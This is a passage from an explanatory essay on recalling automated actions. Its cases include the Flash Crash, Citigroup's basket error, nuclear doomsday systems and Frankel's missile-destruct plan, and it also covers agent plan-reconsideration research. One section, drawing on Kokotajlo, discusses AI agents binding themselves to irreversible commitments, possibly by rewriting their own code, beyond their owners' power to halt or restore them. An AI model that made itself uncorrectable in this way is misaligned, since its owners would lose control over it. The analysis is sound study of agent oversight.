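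The automated sale was not the only cause of the crash. Chilton (2010), in *Crash Cart*, his statement as a CFTC commissioner, concluded that "there was no one culprit" and pointed to bad economic news from Europe that had unsettled the market all day. By the time the program began, the value of waiting buy orders in the E-Mini had fallen by 55% since the morning. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2011), in *The Flash Crash*, used detailed trading records to study how traders behaved during the sale. Slides from an earlier version of their work, *The Flash Crash: The Impact of High Frequency Trading on an Electronic Market*, describe high-frequency traders as following their usual strategy, only faster. They began trading against a price movement after about four seconds on 6 May, compared with about ten seconds on the three preceding days.

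Menkveld and Yueshen's *The Flash Crash: A Cautionary Tale About Highly Fragmented Markets* (2019) offers suggestive evidence for another cause, a breakdown in arbitrage. Arbitrageurs buy where something is cheap and sell where it is more expensive, which lets a seller in one market reach buyers in others. When they stop, a large seller has to rely on the buyers in its own market and may have to accept much lower prices. The US government later alleged that the trader Navinder Sarao had helped cause the crash by placing orders he meant to cancel, although a large, badly designed sale in a nervous market can explain the crash without him.

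The sell program was probably an important cause, but it did so much damage because buyers were already scarce. Whichever account is right, a minimum price would have made the program stop selling during the worst of the fall, without anyone having to notice the problem.

### Citigroup's mistaken basket

On 2 May 2022, automatic limits at Citigroup's London business stopped most of a mistaken order. The two regulators that fined the business, the Financial Conduct Authority and the Prudential Regulation Authority, each describe the morning in detail in a *Final Notice* (2024).

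A trader who wanted to sell a basket of European shares worth $58 million typed 58 million into the field for the number of units instead of the field for the value. Each unit was worth thousands of dollars, so this created a basket worth $444 billion. The trader checked one figure on the screen, which should have shown the true value, but a data feed was down and the system used a price of −1, so the screen showed −58,000,000, which looked right.

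At 8:56 a single pop-up listed 711 warnings, of which only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. The trader overrode every warning that traders could override. Limits on individual shares, which nobody could override, stopped $248 billion of the basket. A last confirmation box showed the remaining total of about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK". Further checks blocked another $7 billion.

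The remaining $189 billion of orders went to an algorithm designed to sell them in small pieces over the rest of the day. While it was selling, other automatic controls suspended orders worth $163 billion. At 9:07 the trader looked at a risk report, saw a large and growing negative position where there should have been a positive one, and found the mistake. After several attempts, the trader cancelled the remaining orders at 9:10:30. By then the algorithm had sold $1.4 billion of shares, less than 1% of what it had received. Citigroup lost $48 million.

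Selling in small pieces gave a person time to cancel most of the orders before they reached their commit point. The recall still took almost 14 minutes from the first orders, and the trader noticed nothing for about ten of those minutes. Because of planned leave, the team that usually monitored such orders had handed over to another desk six minutes before the mistake. That desk did not escalate 284 alerts about unusually large orders, and as prices fell, its staff phoned colleagues and read newswires to find out why. Another monitoring team emailed the desk about the orders 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled them.

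A limit on the value of the whole basket would have prevented the incident. Citigroup's New York desk had used one since 2013, and by 2022 it was set at $4 billion, nearly 70 times what the London trader meant to sell. The London business added the same limit 11 days after the mistake. It also tightened a control that suspends trading in a share if its price has moved by more than a set percentage since the order. Staff had raised that percentage from 5% to 15% during the market turmoil of March 2020, and nobody had reviewed it since.

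### Limits, kill functions and pauses

Regulators rely on three kinds of control, which affect recall time in different ways.

| Control | Effect on recall time | What can still go wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pre-trade limit | Removes the wait for a person to notice, decide and send a halt order | Errors that stay below the limit |
| Kill function | Shortens delivering the halt order and having it take effect | Slow noticing and slow decisions |
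| Exchange pause | Leaves the firm's recall time as it was, but postpones the next commit points | Errors that do not move prices far enough to trigger it |

In the United States, SEC Rule 15c3-5 requires brokers with direct market access to have pre-trade controls reasonably designed to block orders that would take the firm or a customer past a preset credit or capital limit. The controls must also catch orders that have an erroneous price or size or look like duplicates. The firm must review the controls regularly, and its chief executive must certify them every year. The SEC adopted the rule in November 2010, so it already applied to Knight, which paid $12 million in the first case the agency brought under it, according to the SEC (2013). Knight checked orders before they reached SMARS but lacked an adequate check on the orders leaving it. Comparing the orders leaving SMARS with those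 entering it would have exposed the duplicates.

An AI agent's harness could apply the same kind of limit, for instance by blocking every email after the fiftieth in an hour. Like a trading limit, this would work before anyone knew what was wrong.

The EU's kill function is meant for errors that get past the limits. Article 12 of the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) requires a firm that trades by algorithm to be able to cancel immediately any or all of its unexecuted orders on any or all trading venues. Guidance from the EU's markets regulator, ESMA (2017), indicates that this need not be one button for the entire firm. Based on the average rate of selling, an instant cancellation at 9:07 would have prevented roughly $300 million of Citigroup's sales. Cancelling Knight's unexecuted orders would have achieved little unless the firm also stopped SMARS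 from sending more.

The UK has its own version of these rules. The relevant chapter was last updated on 23 October 2025, according to the FCA's edition of *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589*. The UK version requires firms to establish methods for developing and testing a trading algorithm before they deploy or substantially update it. According to the Prudential Regulation Authority, Citigroup had tested its systems one at a time but had not tested how an order passed from one to the next.

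An exchange can pause trading without any action by the firm that made the mistake. In 2010 the market-wide halt did not take effect because the 9.16% fall in the Dow Jones index was too small to trigger it, as the SEC told Congress. The SEC and the exchanges then introduced a pilot that paused trading in a share for five minutes if its price had moved 10% in the previous five. Such a pause would probably have missed most of Knight's trading. Of the 154 affected shares, the SEC counted only 37 in which the price moved more than 10% and Knight made up over half the trading.

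### Why firms offset a trade instead of undoing it

Once a trade has taken place, cancelling orders cannot reverse it. The other party now owns the shares or the money and may have traded again within seconds, so reversing the first trade could disrupt later ones between people who made no mistake. Instead, the firm usually compensates for the trade by buying back what it sold or selling what it bought, at the current price and with anyone willing to trade. Knight lost about 7% of the value of its unwanted positions, and Citigroup lost about 3.4% of the value of what it had sold.

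Exchanges can cancel some trades after they are made. After the market closed on 6 May 2010, the exchanges and the brokers' self-regulatory body cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60% above or below the 2:40 p.m. price. A sale at half the 2:40 p.m. price still stood. The possibility of cancellation had also given firms a reason to stop trading during the crash. If a firm bought shares cheaply and resold them, and the exchange then cancelled only the purchase, the firm would owe shares it no longer had. In September 2010 the SEC approved more objective rules for cancelling trades, so that firms could tell in advance which trades would stand.

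## Why would anyone build a weapon or a threat that cannot be called back?

The main argument for giving up recall on purpose is that others may behave differently from the start if they can see that a plan will go ahead whatever happens. They may take a threat more seriously when nobody can withdraw it. Similarly, people are more willing to make a deal when it is final. A trader who buys shares in a crash, for example, wants to know that the exchange will not cancel the purchase afterwards.

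### How binding yourself changes what others do

The economist Thomas Schelling developed this argument in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). He noted that carrying out a threat often hurts the person who made it. Suppose a country threatens to answer a nuclear attack with nuclear weapons. Once its cities are destroyed, firing back will not restore them and may bring more strikes. An attacker who expects the victim to see this may not believe the threat. The country can make the threat believable by removing its own ability to hold back.

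The ropes that held Ulysses worked whether or not the Sirens knew about them, but Schelling's kind of commitment works by influencing the other side's choice. The other side therefore has to learn of the commitment in time to choose differently, and it needs a way out. If an army burns the bridge behind it, the enemy knows that the army cannot retreat, but this helps the army only if the enemy can retreat instead.

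A promise, like a threat, is more credible when whoever makes it can't back out. Schelling pointed out that a company benefits from others' right to sue it, since nobody would lend it money if it were free not to repay.

### The game of chicken

In the game of chicken, two drivers head straight for each other, and the one who swerves loses face. The table gives one driver's payoffs.

| | Rival yields | Rival drives on |
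| --- | --- | --- |
| You yield | 0 | −1 |
| You drive on | +1 | −10 |

If you throw your steering wheel out of the window and your rival sees it, the rival has to choose between swerving (−1) and crashing (−10). A rival who can still steer will swerve, and you gain 1.

The danger is that the rival has already thrown out a steering wheel without your noticing. Let *q* be the chance of this, and assume that a player who has not committed always yields. Your average payoff is then

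- if you commit: (1 − *q*) × 1 + *q* × (−10) = 1 − 11*q*
- if you do not: (1 − *q*) × 0 + *q* × (−1) = −*q*

Committing is better than yielding only if 1 − 11*q* > −*q*, which means *q* < 10%. If *q* is 5%, committing is worth 0.45 on average and yielding is worth −0.05. If *q* is 20%, committing is worth −1.2 and yielding is worth −0.2.

A worse crash lowers the threshold. If the crash costs 100 instead of 10, committing pays only when *q* is below 1%.

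The same calculation applies when both players must decide at once without seeing each other's choice. If each commits 10% of the time, neither can do better by changing. They crash in one game out of a hundred and lose 0.1 each on average, whereas two players who could not commit at all would both yield and get 0. Being able to commit helps a player who does it first and in plain view, but it leaves both players worse off when they must choose blind.

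### Kahn's doomsday machine

Herman Kahn, a nuclear strategist at the RAND Corporation, described an extreme version of this argument in *On Thermonuclear War* (1960). In a passage that Air & Space Forces Magazine reprinted, he imagined spending perhaps $10 billion on a device "whose only function is to destroy all human life". A computer would set it off after detecting a specified attack, such as several nuclear explosions on American soil. An enemy could not prevent the retaliation by threats or persuasion.

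Kahn used the machine to show that a weapon should not be judged only by how strongly it discourages an attack. By that measure, the machine is hard to beat. He also wanted a deterrent that people could control, because deterrence may fail, and the machine would then kill everyone before anyone could reconsider. Readers often thought he advocated such devices, especially after the film *Dr. Strangelove* (1964) parodied the idea. According to the magazine's introduction, however, nobody opposed this kind of thinking more than Kahn did.

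### How the Soviet Perimeter system works

The Soviet Union built a real system that people often compare with Kahn's machine. It was meant for the case in which a first strike killed the leaders in Moscow or cut them off before they could order retaliation. Western writers call it the Dead Hand, or Perimeter. Podvig (2026), in *Is the Dead Hand back?*, distinguishes the two. The Dead Hand is a general way of organizing command, and Perimeter is one of several communication systems that serve it. By his account, retaliation would proceed as follows:

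1. The early-warning system detects an attack, and the leadership issues a *preliminary command*. This launches nothing, but it enables command posts to transmit a launch order.
2. The command posts wait for a launch order from the central command post.
3. If they lose contact with the leadership and also have positive confirmation of an attack, such as nuclear explosions on Soviet territory, they can issue the order themselves.
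4. Perimeter's command missiles fly over the country and broadcast the order directly to the missile silos. Missiles that have survived in their silos then launch automatically, without their crews going through the launch procedures. Later versions could also reach mobile missiles, submarines and bombers.

Perimeter is therefore a conditional commitment. After a false alarm, the leaders would still be alive and in contact, and no explosions would follow, so a command post would have no grounds to act on its own. Lost contact alone would not trigger a launch, whereas an AI agent's owner can set up a task that starts just because a regular signal has stopped.

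The arrangement could even make leaders more patient, because they have less reason to fire on an uncertain warning if retaliation does not depend on their survival. This fits Podvig's statement that, from the early 1970s, Soviet forces planned mainly to absorb an attack and then retaliate.

The preliminary command is a weak point because leaders issue it before they know whether the attack is real. Podvig recounts a case from a book by Valery Yarynich in which the Soviet missile forces' command centre issued one by mistake. One missile division followed the procedures and raised its readiness, while the others recognized the error and did nothing. Doing nothing was the safe response here, although in Hawaii an officer's failure to respond delayed a cancellation.

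### Did Perimeter need a human crew?

Bruce Blair, a former launch officer for American Minuteman missiles, made the system widely known in the West with his opinion article *Russia's Doomsday Weapons* (1993). The article described a test on 13 November 1984, when American intelligence tracked two Soviet missiles fired 40 minutes apart. The test had seemed unremarkable at the time, but Blair identified it as an exercise of a system that could automatically launch thousands of warheads if an attack killed the top commanders. The Independent reported that other specialists thought this unlikely but by no means impossible.

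Later writers disagreed about whether anyone had to approve the launch. *The Dead Hand* (2009) discussed interviews suggesting that the designers might have removed human control altogether. *Could Norway Trigger a Nuclear War?*, a PONARS Eurasia memo on the Russian command system, found "little, if any, hard evidence" for a system that would launch automatically on receiving a warning.

Part of the confusion comes from the word "automatic". A missile that leaves its silo without a local crew is automatic in one sense, but someone higher in the chain of command may still have decided to launch it. Podvig's *Dr. Strangelove meets reality* (2006) criticizes Blair for confusing this kind of launch with one that no human ordered.

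The best documentary evidence is an internal Communist Party memo from 1985, which Podvig published with that article. In it, Oleg Belyakov, who headed the Central Committee's department for military industry, complained that officials had neglected a proposal for "a fully automated retaliatory strike system", which the top command would switch on in a crisis. If he was right, the fully automatic system was not in operation in 1985, but the memo doesn't show what officials did later.

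In 2006 Podvig wrote that the Soviet Union never built such a system and that Perimeter had no automatic response. By 2026 his account was slightly different. He said the equipment could have run automatically in the 1980s, but the Soviets did not run it that way. He was responding partly to Victor Khalin, a retired general who helped upgrade one of the command posts after 2005. Khalin has written that it can now work in both an "automated" mode, in which a person takes the final step, and an "automatic" mode that doesn't need one.

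Podvig doubts that this difference matters much at the command post, because an officer under orders to turn a key when a red light comes on does roughly what a wire would do. This is true if the officer always obeys, but the divisions that ignored the mistaken preliminary command show that people sometimes don't, and a crew is a safeguard only to the extent that it might refuse. Podvig is more concerned about the earlier stage, where computers already help to assess the warning and leaders may act on it without much thought.

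### What is Perimeter's status now?

Recent reporting centres on Object 1335, a command post inside Kosvinsky Kamen, a mountain in the Urals. In *Military documents reveal how Russia has reactivated a top-secret doomsday system* (2026), the Danish investigative outlet Danwatch used Russian military procurement records to trace a large expansion there. Between 2018 and 2024 the military ordered more than 600 kilometres of electric cable and enough steel for three Eiffel Towers. Danwatch presented the expansion as the return of a dormant system.

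Podvig accepts that Russia has completed a significant upgrade but rejects the word "reactivated", because nobody ever switched the system off. The Dossier Center, one of Danwatch's partners, found and published a poster that gives a history of the military unit at the site. Construction began in 1982, and Podvig reads the chronology as clear evidence that the post has operated for some time without a break. If so, it was in service throughout 2025, between the last recorded purchase and the news reports of September 2026. He also stresses that Object 1335 is one of several reserve command posts, some of them in aircraft.

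The reasons for the upgrade are less certain. Jeffrey Lewis, an arms-control scholar quoted in Esina's 2026 article in *Rossiyskaya Gazeta*, thinks Russia is worried about growing American capabilities. Podvig sees it as ordinary maintenance of a nuclear force, which needs a command system that can survive an attack. Both could be true, since improvements in an opponent's weapons change what a command post has to survive.

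### Why secrecy weakened the deterrent

According to a Ploughshares working paper, deterrence requires a potential attacker to be convinced that devastating retaliation will unavoidably follow. A secret system cannot convince the attacker of this. It is like a driver in a game of chicken who throws out the steering wheel where the other driver cannot see it, and so gives up control but gains nothing. Slate makes the same point about the Soviet system, arguing that a hidden doomsday machine is useful only for retaliation, not for deterrence.

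Belyakov understood this, and after describing the automatic system he added that switching it on should come "with a notification to the adversary". But the Soviet Union kept Perimeter secret, and Blair's article appeared almost nine years after the test it described. During those years the system could have retaliated, but it could hardly have deterred an attack by anyone who did not know about it.

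Even as a secret, Perimeter could have reassured Soviet leaders that they did not need to fire first, and an enemy cannot target a command post it doesn't know about. But secrecy gave up the deterrent effect in Schelling's argument, which depends on the enemy knowing about the threat. American planners who thought they could paralyse the Soviet command might have found a first strike more attractive than it really was.

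### Bombers could turn back, missiles could not

In the 1950s the United States relied mainly on bombers, which took hours to reach the Soviet Union. The National Security Archive describes Positive Control, a system President Eisenhower approved in 1958. Commanders could launch nuclear-armed bombers at the first sign of danger, and the crews would circle while they awaited orders. They were to return if no order to attack arrived. This protected the bombers from a surprise attack without committing anyone to war.

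A bomber that lost contact with headquarters was therefore supposed to return home, whereas in the Soviet arrangement lost contact helps satisfy the conditions for firing.

A ballistic missile passes its commit point when it leaves the ground, so leaders have to judge a warning before launching. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists (2016), military personnel have three or four minutes to decide whether a warning is genuine. A bomber's long flight leaves time for recall, as the mail queue did in the email example.

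Even bombers were harder to recall than their flight time suggests. Daniel Ellsberg, who studied nuclear command for RAND around 1960 and later leaked the Pentagon Papers, told The Real News Network that once crews had received an authenticated order to attack, no authenticated order could stop them, even with hours still to fly. A president who changed his mind during the flight had no approved way to tell them.

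Ellsberg heard two explanations for the missing stop order. The official one was that the Soviets might learn the stop code and use it to turn back a real attack. Air Force officers told him the real concern was that their own president might lose his nerve or accept a Soviet surrender. If Ellsberg is right, the officers wanted to keep the president from calling back an attack, even though he was entitled to give the orders. This is one man's recollection, decades later, of private conversations, although he says he knew the order was missing from both the Pacific forces and Strategic Air Command, which ran the long-range bombers. When the interviewer asked whether this was still the case, Ellsberg said no, but then talked about locks on the weapons rather than a stop order.

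Ellsberg's account of a small American base at Kunsan, South Korea, shows how the rule about returning home could fail. The commander had ten planes, each with a bomb of about 1.1 megatons. He was under orders not to launch the planes without authority, but he told Ellsberg he would launch them anyway if he thought they were in danger. The pilots could lose radio contact within minutes. When Ellsberg asked what they would do if no order followed, the commander said he thought they would come back, or "most of them". He added that if one plane went on to its target, the rest might as well go too.

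### Frankel's plan to destroy missiles in flight

A missile cannot turn back, but its owner could destroy it in flight. Safety officers already do this with test missiles that go off course. In *Aborting Unauthorized Launches of Nuclear-armed Ballistic Missiles through Postlaunch Destruction*, the physicist Frankel (1990) proposed making it possible to destroy nuclear-armed missiles in the same way. Frankel noted that in 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union had each agreed to make every effort to render harmless or destroy any of its nuclear weapons involved in an accidental or unauthorized launch. Nearly two decades later, the United States had deployed no means of doing so.

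In Frankel's design, sensors report each launch to a control centre. If nobody authorized the launch, the centre sends a coded signal by satellite to the warhead and tells the target country what has happened. The satellite would need a transmitter of only about 12 watts. Disarming the warhead silently would be simplest, but the target country would still see it coming on radar and might fire back. Frankel wanted an explosion that the target country could detect, because a recall, like a threat, works only if the other side believes it. He even considered a very small nuclear explosion high above the earth, since a country could fake a conventional one.

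Most of the objections were that an enemy could use the system to disarm the country that installed it. Amida's *Disabling a Nuclear Weapon in Midflight* quotes the journalist Eric Schlosser, who wrote that Strategic Air Command had refused to put such devices on its operational missiles because it feared that the Soviets might detonate them all in flight. Frankel argued that an enemy was very unlikely to guess the code. A code of 32 binary digits has about 4.3 billion possible values, so an enemy allowed 100 tries would have about a one in 43 million chance of success. Stealing a code is easier than guessing it, and to guard against theft he proposed changing the codes regularly and splitting them between several centres.

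Frankel also proposed a second code that would permanently switch off the destruct mechanism. Leaders would send it once they had made a final decision to attack, after which a stolen destruct code would be useless. This answers the military's objection, but it makes a deliberate attack irrevocable again. Frankel's system would have stopped a launch by a rogue crew. It would not have helped a president who wanted to call off an attack after sending the second code, which is the case Ellsberg's officers were worried about.

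Retired submarine commanders told Frankel that the extra equipment might make their missiles less reliable, though they disliked it less than locks that would stop them from firing.

The effect on leaders is harder to judge. If they launched on a warning and left the destruct system on, they would have about 20 more minutes to find out whether the warning was true. Frankel thought this would make a threat to launch on warning more believable and so a better deterrent. It might also make leaders quicker to launch, or tempt them to fire missiles as a bluff and destroy them at the last moment. Frankel replied that nothing in 40 years of nuclear history made such a bluff seem realistic. But no leader in those years had a missile that could be used this way, so the record is weak evidence of what a leader would do with one.

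### Weighing deterrence against false launches

An irrevocable threat prevents some attacks and causes some disasters. To compare them, let *a* be the yearly chance of an attack if leaders can still recall the retaliation, and *b* the chance if they cannot. Let *s* be the number of serious false alarms per year, *m* the share of them that would lead to a launch that recall would have stopped, and *k* the harm from a false launch divided by the harm from an attack. Giving up recall is worthwhile only if

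*a* − *b* > *s* × *m* × *k*.

The following numbers are illustrative, since nobody knows the true ones. Suppose irrevocability cuts the yearly chance of attack from 0.5% to 0.4%, there is one serious false alarm every ten years, and a false launch is as bad as an attack. Then

0.001 > 0.1 × *m* × 1,

so *m* must be below 1%. If one false alarm in 200 would lead to such a launch, giving up recall is worthwhile. If one in 50 would, it causes twice as much harm as it prevents. With a secret system *b* is the same as *a*, so the left side is zero and any risk of a false launch makes it a bad bargain.

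Kahn's machine makes *k* enormous. If a false launch is ten times as bad as an attack, *m* has to be below 0.1%. The inequality also slightly overstates the case for irrevocability, because it leaves out the extra deaths if an attack happens anyway and nobody can limit the response.

Historians can count false alarms, but they can only guess how many attacks a threat prevented. Ellsberg described several alarms in his interview. In 1979 someone loaded a training tape into the American warning system, and the national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, was about to wake the president when he learned in another call that the attack was not real. The next year a faulty computer chip caused two more false alarms. A few years later a Soviet officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged correctly that a satellite warning of American missiles was false. In 1995 a Norwegian research rocket set off a false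 alarm in Russia.

Nobody launched in any of these cases, which is some evidence that *m* is small but far from enough to show that it is below 1%. Even if 5% of false alarms led to launches, five alarms would pass without a launch about 77% of the time.

### Would AI agents race to commit first?

If the first to commit wins, everyone has a reason to hurry. In *The Commitment Races problem* (2019), AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo applied this worry to advanced AI. He considered agents that choose purely by the expected consequences of their actions. Such an agent will threaten others when it expects them to give in, and it will itself give in to a believable threat. Each agent would therefore like to commit before it learns of the other's commitment. Who counts as first depends on what each agent knows, and an agent may even gain by choosing not to find out whether the other has committed.

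But an agent that commits early has had little time to think. In Kokotajlo's example, two AI systems each resolve to punish anyone who bullies them, but they use slightly different rules for what counts as a fair demand. When they meet years later, each regards the other as a bully and neither can back down.

Reasonable rules for dividing a resource can conflict. Suppose two agents share 100 hours of computing time, but the second can use at most 50. One standard rule, the Nash bargaining solution, maximizes the product of the two shares, which gives each agent 50 hours. Another, the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, gives each agent the same fraction of the most it could have used, which is about 67 hours for the first and 33 for the second. If the first agent has committed to taking 67 hours and the second to taking 50, their claims total 117 hours, more than the 100 available.

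Kokotajlo answers several objections. One is that intelligent agents would foresee the disaster and choose better commitments. He replies that they would want to think longer, but any delay might let a rival commit first. Another is that brutal threats should be rare among AI systems because they are rare among people. He replies that a person cannot easily make an unbreakable vow, while an AI system might do so by changing its own code. The AI system might also be able to prove its commitment to others more easily and have less to fear from retaliation or a bad reputation. A third objection is that an agent foolish enough to be persuaded by "commit now, before the others do" would be too foolish to be dangerous. Kokotajlo hopes so but would not count on it.

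The calculation for the game of chicken partly supports the sceptics. An agent that expects its rivals to be racing should also expect a high chance that one has already committed, and if that chance is above 10%, it does better to yield. This limits the race among agents that estimate the chance well. But an agent that puts the chance at 5% when it is really 30% will commit and lose 2.3 on average, instead of the 0.3 it would have lost by yielding.

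Agents can also resist unfair demands without promising a war. Suppose the second agent considers 50 hours fair and faces a demand for 67. It could accept with a probability of 74% and otherwise refuse to share at all. The first agent would then expect 0.74 × 67, or just under 50 hours, so it would gain nothing by asking for more than 50. If the two honestly disagree about fairness, they still reach a deal about three times in four. This is still a commitment, because the second agent has to be willing to refuse the rest of the time, but a mistake would waste some computing time rather than start a fight that neither can end.

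Kokotajlo's argument is theoretical, and he was not sure the problem would be a big one. The argument also assumes that an agent can bind itself. An agent cannot make its commitment irreversible without its owner's help as long as the owner can halt it and restore an earlier version. A race between companies or governments could weaken that protection, because the owners might see an advantage in giving up control.

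### How much irrevocability does a threat need?

A threat may work even when the attacker thinks retaliation is unlikely. Suppose an attacker would gain *G* from an attack and lose *L* if the victim retaliates, which happens with probability *r*. The attack is a bad bet whenever

*r* × *L* > *G*.

If retaliation would harm an attacker 100 times as much as it hopes to gain, a chance of retaliation just over 1% is enough to deter it. Schelling also allowed for uncertain retaliation, which he called "the threat that leaves something to chance". American policy has relied on doubt too. The National Security Archive (2019) documents long-standing reluctance among White House science advisers and Pentagon planners to base retaliation on a warning alone. President Reagan nevertheless kept the option open, partly to leave Moscow uncertain about what he would do.

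Attackers do not always calculate this carefully, and one who expects to win quickly may ignore a small chance of ruin. Even so, most purposes of an irrevocable threat do not seem to require that it be completely irrevocable.

| Purpose | What has to be fixed | Would a weaker commitment do? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Winning a standoff such as chicken | You cannot yield before your rival does | Yes, one that expires once the rival has had to choose |
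| Retaliating after the leaders are dead | Someone else can give the order | Yes, one that depends on lost contact and confirmed explosions |
| Keeping an enemy from forging a stop order | Crews can tell real orders from false ones | Yes, if the codes are secure |
| Retaliating when your own leaders no longer want to | Nobody on your side can stop it | Only if some doubt about retaliation is enough to deter |

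The case for total irrevocability is strongest for the purpose in the last row. Ellsberg asked why Brzezinski would have woken President Carter at all in 1979, since firing back would have saved no one. If an attacker is sure that the victim's leaders will reason this way, any ability to recall the retaliation weakens the threat. But a mistake also does the most harm here, because the system is designed to ignore the leaders who could recognize a false alarm.

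A commitment that expires has to last until the confrontation is over. In a game of chicken, if a driver's locked steering unlocks before the cars meet, the rival can wait for it to unlock. Once the cars have passed each other, keeping the steering locked brings no benefit and leaves the driver unable to avoid the next obstacle. Leases put the same kind of time limit on an agent's ordinary work by letting its permission to act lapse unless someone renews it.

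Most AI agents have nobody to deter, so an agent that books travel or maintains a database gains nothing by convincing others that it will never stop. Its owner may reasonably worry that an impostor will send a false halt order, but the harness can guard against this by checking who sent the order.

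## When should an agent keep to its plan and when should it reconsider?

Even an agent with nobody to deter has a reason to stick to its plan, because reconsidering takes time. It would get little done if it reopened every decision whenever something changed, but it has to reconsider sometimes or it will carry on with plans that no longer make sense. How often it should do so depends on how fast its surroundings change, how long it takes to think again and how much harm its next step could do.

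### Why plans need to resist reconsideration

In *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987), the philosopher Michael Bratman treated intentions as parts of larger, unfinished plans that shape what a person thinks about next. *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning* (1988), which he wrote with the AI researchers David Israel and Martha Pollack, applied this idea to artificial agents. It started from a problem with decision theory, in which an agent picks the action with the highest expected value. An agent with unlimited computing power could recalculate this at every instant, but a real agent needs time, and the longer it deliberates, the more likely the world is to change in a way that makes the calculation wrong.

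A plan reduces how much an agent has to think about. Someone who has decided to go to a meeting can work out how to get there, ignore options that would make her miss it, and arrange the rest of her day assuming she will attend. She would lose these benefits if she kept asking herself whether to go. But a plan can leave some details open. She may decide to buy a book on the way back without yet choosing a route or a credit card.

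Bratman and colleagues proposed giving an agent a filter that checks whether each new option fits its existing plans. The agent ignores options that don't fit unless they meet one of several preset conditions that override the filter. After an override, the agent considers the new option but may still keep its original plan. Knight Capital had no such override, so the error emails its staff left unread did not interrupt the day's plan.

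Bratman and colleagues illustrated how hard it is to set the override with Rosie, an imaginary robot that goes to fix a computer screen and brings a new picture tube. In one version, Rosie finds that the contrast is turned down, so it is well worth dropping the plan and turning the contrast up. In another, the old tube can be repaired. Rosie weighs repair against replacement and finds repair slightly better, but the gain is worth less than the time spent deciding. In a third, Rosie sees a spare tube of a slightly different kind and carries on without comparing the two. Even if the spare is slightly better, Rosie is right to ignore it if the comparison would have kept it from more important work.

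No rule gets every such case right. If a robot always knew when reconsidering would lead to a worthwhile change, it could make the change without reconsidering. A designer therefore has to choose which mistakes to accept. If picture tubes are expensive, Rosie should reconsider whenever a cheaper repair comes up, although this will sometimes waste time. Rosie should ignore an alternative tube when the available ones are nearly the same, even though this sometimes means fitting the worse one.

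### When does an agent drop an intention?

A designer also has to decide which events should end an intention. Rao and Georgeff (1991) used formal logic to define three strategies for this in *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture*, where BDI stands for belief, desire and intention. The table applies the strategies to an agent that intends to buy a concert ticket.

| Commitment | The agent keeps the intention until | What happens with the ticket |
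| --- | --- | --- |
| Blind | it believes it has achieved the result | It keeps trying after the concert has sold out |
| Single-minded | it believes it has achieved the result, or no longer believes the result is possible | It gives up when it learns that the concert has sold out |
| Open-minded | it believes it has achieved the result, or no longer has the result as a goal | It also gives up if getting a ticket stops being one of its goals |

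Rao and Georgeff require an agent to believe that its goals are achievable. An open-minded agent therefore drops an intention whenever a single-minded agent would, and in some other cases too.

All three strategies depend on what the agent believes, which may be wrong. This matters most for blind commitment. Rao and Georgeff also assume that no agent holds an intention forever, and they prove that a blindly committed agent will then eventually believe it has succeeded. If the task has become impossible, that belief must be false. Single-minded commitment lets the agent give up without first believing that it has succeeded.

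A designer can also mix the strategies, for example by making an agent open-minded about its ends but single-minded about its means. Such an agent could abandon a trip to Lyon, but once it had chosen the train, it would not reconsider flying unless the train became impossible.

### What the Tileworld experiments found

Researchers used a simulation called Tileworld to measure how often an agent should reconsider its plan. In the original version, from Pollack and Ringuette's *Introducing the Tileworld* (1990), a simulated robot pushes tiles across a grid into holes and scores points for each hole it fills. Holes appear and disappear over time, so the robot's target may vanish, or a better one may appear, before the robot gets there.

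Kinny and Georgeff (1991), in *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents*, used a simpler version in which the agent fills a hole by walking to it. They compared a *bold* agent, which finishes its current plan before making another, with a *cautious* agent, which reconsiders at every clock tick, and with agents that reconsider after a set number of ticks. The bold agent did better when the world changed slowly, because it wasted no time reopening decisions. The cautious agent did best when the world changed very fast. Cariani, in *Intention Reconsideration in Artificial Agents*, recounts these results but objects to the word "bold" and would call such an agent stubborn.

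Schut and Wooldridge, in *Principles of Intention Reconsideration*, examined how planning time affects this comparison. Their agents worked on a 20-by-20 grid for 15,000 time steps, with 25 trials for each setting. They varied the speed of the world relative to the agent from 1 to 80 and the planning time from 0 to 4 steps. They scored each agent by the share of available points it collected.

When planning took no time, the bold agent did better than the cautious agent up to a speed of about 28 and worse above that. When planning took four steps, the cautious agent's performance dropped most because it made a new plan before every move, spending about four steps planning for each step it walked.

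Schut and Wooldridge also tested an adaptive agent that decided for itself when to reconsider. Let *d* be its distance from the hole it is heading for, *D* its average distance from all squares on the grid, and *n* the estimated number of holes that have appeared since it last deliberated. The agent keeps going if

*d* < *D* ÷ *n*,

and otherwise reconsiders. Suppose *D* is 12 and about two holes have appeared. An agent 4 steps from its target carries on, since 4 is less than 6, and an agent 9 steps away reconsiders. The rule is cheap because the agent estimates *n* from the rate at which holes usually appear and does not have to search the grid for new ones.

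When planning took no time, the adaptive agent beat both the others at every speed. As planning took longer, it scored about the same as the bold agent but made far fewer moves. It also kept to its plans less, which Schut and Wooldridge attribute to how much more can change while the agent is planning. But their rule has no term for the time a new plan will take, so the result may partly reflect that omission, and it is weak evidence that agents should reconsider more often when reconsidering takes longer.

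In *Filtering as a Reasoning-Control Strategy*, Pollack used a more complicated Tileworld, in which the agent also had to keep itself fuelled and could pursue several types of goal. She tested 14 levels of commitment at 11 rates of change and ran each combination 51 times. The most committed agent outscored the least committed one except in the slowest and fastest worlds, where the difference was not statistically significant. Its advantage first grew as the world sped up, because there were more distractions to ignore and less time to think about them. At higher speeds it shrank, because each missed opportunity mattered more.

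Pollack's least committed agent never did best, whereas Kinny and Georgeff's cautious agent did best in worlds that changed quickly. The time the agents needed to think probably explains much of the difference. In Schut and Wooldridge's experiment, the cautious agent did well in a fast-changing world when planning took no time and badly when it took a long time.

### Which changes should make an agent think again?

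An agent that reconsiders its plan every ten steps may do so needlessly, or may respond late to a change that happens between checks. Pollack and Ringuette tested a different rule in Tileworld, a simulation in which an agent earns points by filling holes with tiles. Their agent reconsidered only when a new hole was worth a set number of points more than the one it was working on. That works in Tileworld, but most tasks have no single score for comparing options.

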